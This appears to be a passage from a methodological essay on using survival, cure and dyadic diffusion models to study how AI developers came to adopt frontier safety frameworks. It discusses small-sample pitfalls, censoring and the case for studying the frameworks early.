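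The researcher should also choose the peer group before looking at the results. If none of four candidate peer groups has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 19%. The Forum example above was chosen because it shows perfect separation, so its low probability is not good evidence of a Forum effect.

### Changing the end date

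Mallinson and Jansa's exercise is easy to repeat with the Forum variable. This table uses METR's list, current Forum membership, Firth's correction and the exact test to compare how many of the twenty signatories had adopted a framework by three dates.

| Data end | Members with a framework | Others with a framework | Odds ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 14 | 5 | 0.13 |
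| February 2025 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 14 | 30 | 0.005 |
| December 2025 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 | 17 | 0.024 |

A researcher would have reported no clear relationship at the end of 2024 and a very strong one two months later. The estimate then fell by almost half because two more companies, Nvidia and xAI, adopted frameworks. Every member has now adopted a framework, so any future adoption by a signatory will lower the estimate further.

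### Companies that may never adopt

Ordinary survival models assume that every company would adopt if observed for long enough. A split-population model, also called a cure model, drops this assumption. Let π be the probability that a company will ever adopt, and let f and S describe the timing among companies that will. A company that adopts in month t contributes

π × f(t)

and a company without a framework at the end of month C contributes

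1 − π + π × S(C)

A company that has not adopted a framework may do so later or never. The model is useful because it can separate the factors that affect whether a company ever adopts from those that affect how soon. A legal department, for instance, might make a company more likely to adopt eventually but slower to do so. A model with a single hazard would mix these two effects.

A small π with a high hazard can produce much the same data as a large π with a low hazard. The table below shows the model fitted to the twenty signatories from September 2023 to November 2025, assuming a constant hazard among eventual adopters.

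| Share that will ever adopt, π | Best-fitting monthly hazard | Likelihood relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 1 |
| 80% | 4.2% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 5.4% | 0.24 |

The model fits best if every company eventually adopts, but the data are only about four times as likely under that assumption as they are if no further signatory adopts. By the usual test, a difference this small does not rule out π = 60%. The constant hazard is also unrealistic because of the February deadline, and a more flexible baseline would make π even harder to estimate.

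Mallinson and Jansa think cure models are perhaps most useful once adoptions have reached a true plateau, which is hard to recognise at the time. They also warn that a unit the model classes as "cured" (never going to adopt) may adopt anyway if politics change. Applying the model to frameworks would require several more years of data and a larger population that includes developers outside the Seoul group. Until then, direct evidence, such as Inflection's move away from frontier models, is more reliable.

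A related model, presented in *A Bayesian Split Population Survival Model for Duration Data* (Bagozzi, Joo and colleagues, 2019), handles records that wrongly show an event. IBM would be such a case if a coder had accepted its summary of existing practices as a framework. With so few companies, however, rereading the doubtful documents is more informative than estimating an error rate.

### Pairs of companies

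In a "dyadic" model, each row is a pair of companies in a given month, a potential receiver of a policy and a potential sender. The outcome is 1 if the receiver adopts something that the sender already had in the previous month. Gilardi and Füglister show that this makes it easy to include characteristics of the receiver, the sender and their relationship, such as a common language. They credit the idea to Volden, who used it to study children's health insurance in the American states and found that states were more likely to imitate successful programmes.

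Pairing adds many rows to the data but no new decisions. In February 2025, fifteen companies were at risk and five already had frameworks, which makes 75 pairs. Five companies adopted that month, and each appears to imitate all five earlier adopters, so five decisions become 25 "imitations". Over the whole period, twelve adoptions become about 56 imitations. Gilardi and Füglister recommend adjusting the standard errors for dependence between pairs that share a receiver, but such adjustments are unreliable with so few companies.

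The method can also find imitation where none exists. *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) shows that the standard version tends to overstate imitation severely, because later adopters appear to follow earlier ones even when they act independently. The standard version would count eleven companies as imitating Anthropic and only one as imitating Nvidia, so any characteristic that distinguishes Anthropic from Nvidia would seem to make a company influential.

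Boehmke's correction keeps only pairs in which the receiver has an opportunity to imitate the sender, and it produced much more accurate results in his simulations. But for a single yes-or-no event, a receiver's remaining pairs don't show which sender mattered, because they all have the same outcome. When Meta adopts, all five of its remaining pairs have the outcome 1, and when Mistral does not, all of its pairs have the outcome 0.

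Paired models would be more useful for studying the content of frameworks. A company might copy one developer's thresholds and another's rules on halting deployment, and a researcher could compare the developers it copied from. Volden's programmes had six components, and Gilardi and Füglister used six components for health-insurance subsidies in 26 Swiss cantons. A comparable study of frameworks would need every version of every company's text, coded by element and date.

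The pairs can also come from several policies. Desmarais et al. (2014) note that paired models treat every current adopter as a possible influence on every non-adopter. They describe returning to the timing of adoptions across many policies, which can show whether one state regularly follows another. For AI companies, the other policies could include model cards, bug bounties and vulnerability reporting rules. If Cohere repeatedly acted soon after the same company, that would be better evidence of influence than its one adoption in February 2025. Researchers would first have to date dozens of such policies.

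### When a peer's adoption date is censored

Some models make one company's adoption time depend directly on the adoption times of others. In simplified form:

y(i) = ρ × (the average y of i's peers) + βx(i) + error

Here y is the logarithm of the time to adoption, and ρ measures how strongly companies depend on each other. If a company has not adopted, its y is unknown, so right-censoring affects both its own outcome and a predictor for every company connected to it.

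Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a company has one peer, observed for 27 months without a framework. If the researcher enters 27 months as the peer's adoption time but the peer adopts after 54, the company's predicted adoption time is too short by a factor of √2, or about 29%.

Hays, Schilling and Boehmke (2015), in *Accounting for Right Censoring in Interdependent Duration Analysis*, treat the unknown times as missing data. They fill in several plausible values for each censored time, estimate the model, use the estimates to fill in new values, and repeat. They test the method in simulations and apply it to the dates when states entered the First World War.

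This approach suits cases where companies act on what they expect others to do. Developers may have prepared frameworks in late 2024 because they expected their competitors to meet the Paris deadline, and a count of past adoptions cannot capture that. But eight of the twenty signatories are censored, so two-fifths of the adoption times would come largely from an assumed distribution (the log-normal, in the tested version). The method would be more convincing with a larger population and a smaller share of censored companies. The monthly model avoids this problem because it uses only whether each peer had adopted by the previous month.

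### Studies of corporate adoption

There appears to be no event-history study of frontier safety frameworks on arXiv, although a journal may have published one. Existing papers mostly assess the frameworks' contents, as Stelling and colleagues do. Researchers have, however, used event-history analysis to study how other corporate policies spread.

Davis (1991) found in *Agents without Principles?* that large American companies in the 1980s were more likely to adopt a poison pill, a defence against hostile takeovers, if they shared directors with companies that already had one. *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) compared pills with golden parachutes, which are generous payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Pills spread quickly through shared directors, while parachutes spread more slowly, among companies in the same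 metropolitan area.

In the second comparison, much the same companies followed different peers for different policies, so a researcher can't assume that a channel that mattered for one corporate policy also matters for safety frameworks. These studies also had better conditions than a study of safety frameworks would have. They covered hundreds of companies, whose ties through directors were public and varied between companies. A poison pill is also a fairly standard legal instrument that a board adopts on a particular day. There are few frontier developers, and several are private.

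### The case for studying frameworks early

The main argument against an early study is that its results may not last. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four frameworks in September 2024. An analysis from that time would have explained why a few developers adopted frameworks first, but it could not have covered the companies that later published theirs for the Paris deadline.

Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. Suppose a characteristic shared by half the companies doubles the hazard of adoption. With twelve adoptions, the estimate is significant at the 5% level only if the estimated hazard ratio exceeds three, so any significant estimate would be at least 50% too high. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these overestimates. Mallinson and Jansa worry that this preference has already filled the diffusion literature with false positives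 while contrary findings stay unpublished.

Mallinson and Jansa nevertheless oppose waiting until a policy has spread fully, because waiting could worsen the literature's pro-innovation bias. Researchers can legitimately use an early study to examine what distinguishes the first adopters, if they do not present the answer as a general explanation. The study can also be a baseline for comparing two similar policies, one of which later spreads further. Mallinson and Jansa name the spread of AI policies as a case important enough to study throughout its course.

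Researchers studying company frameworks have another reason to start early, because much of the evidence may not survive. A developer can replace a PDF overnight, and the employees who know why it published may leave. Berry and Berry raised the same objection to surveying officials years after an adoption, since those in the earliest states had probably left or no longer remembered reliably. Researchers can still conduct interviews about the February 2025 frameworks. These could establish what a regression on twelve publication dates cannot, including whose drafts a company had read and when it began writing.
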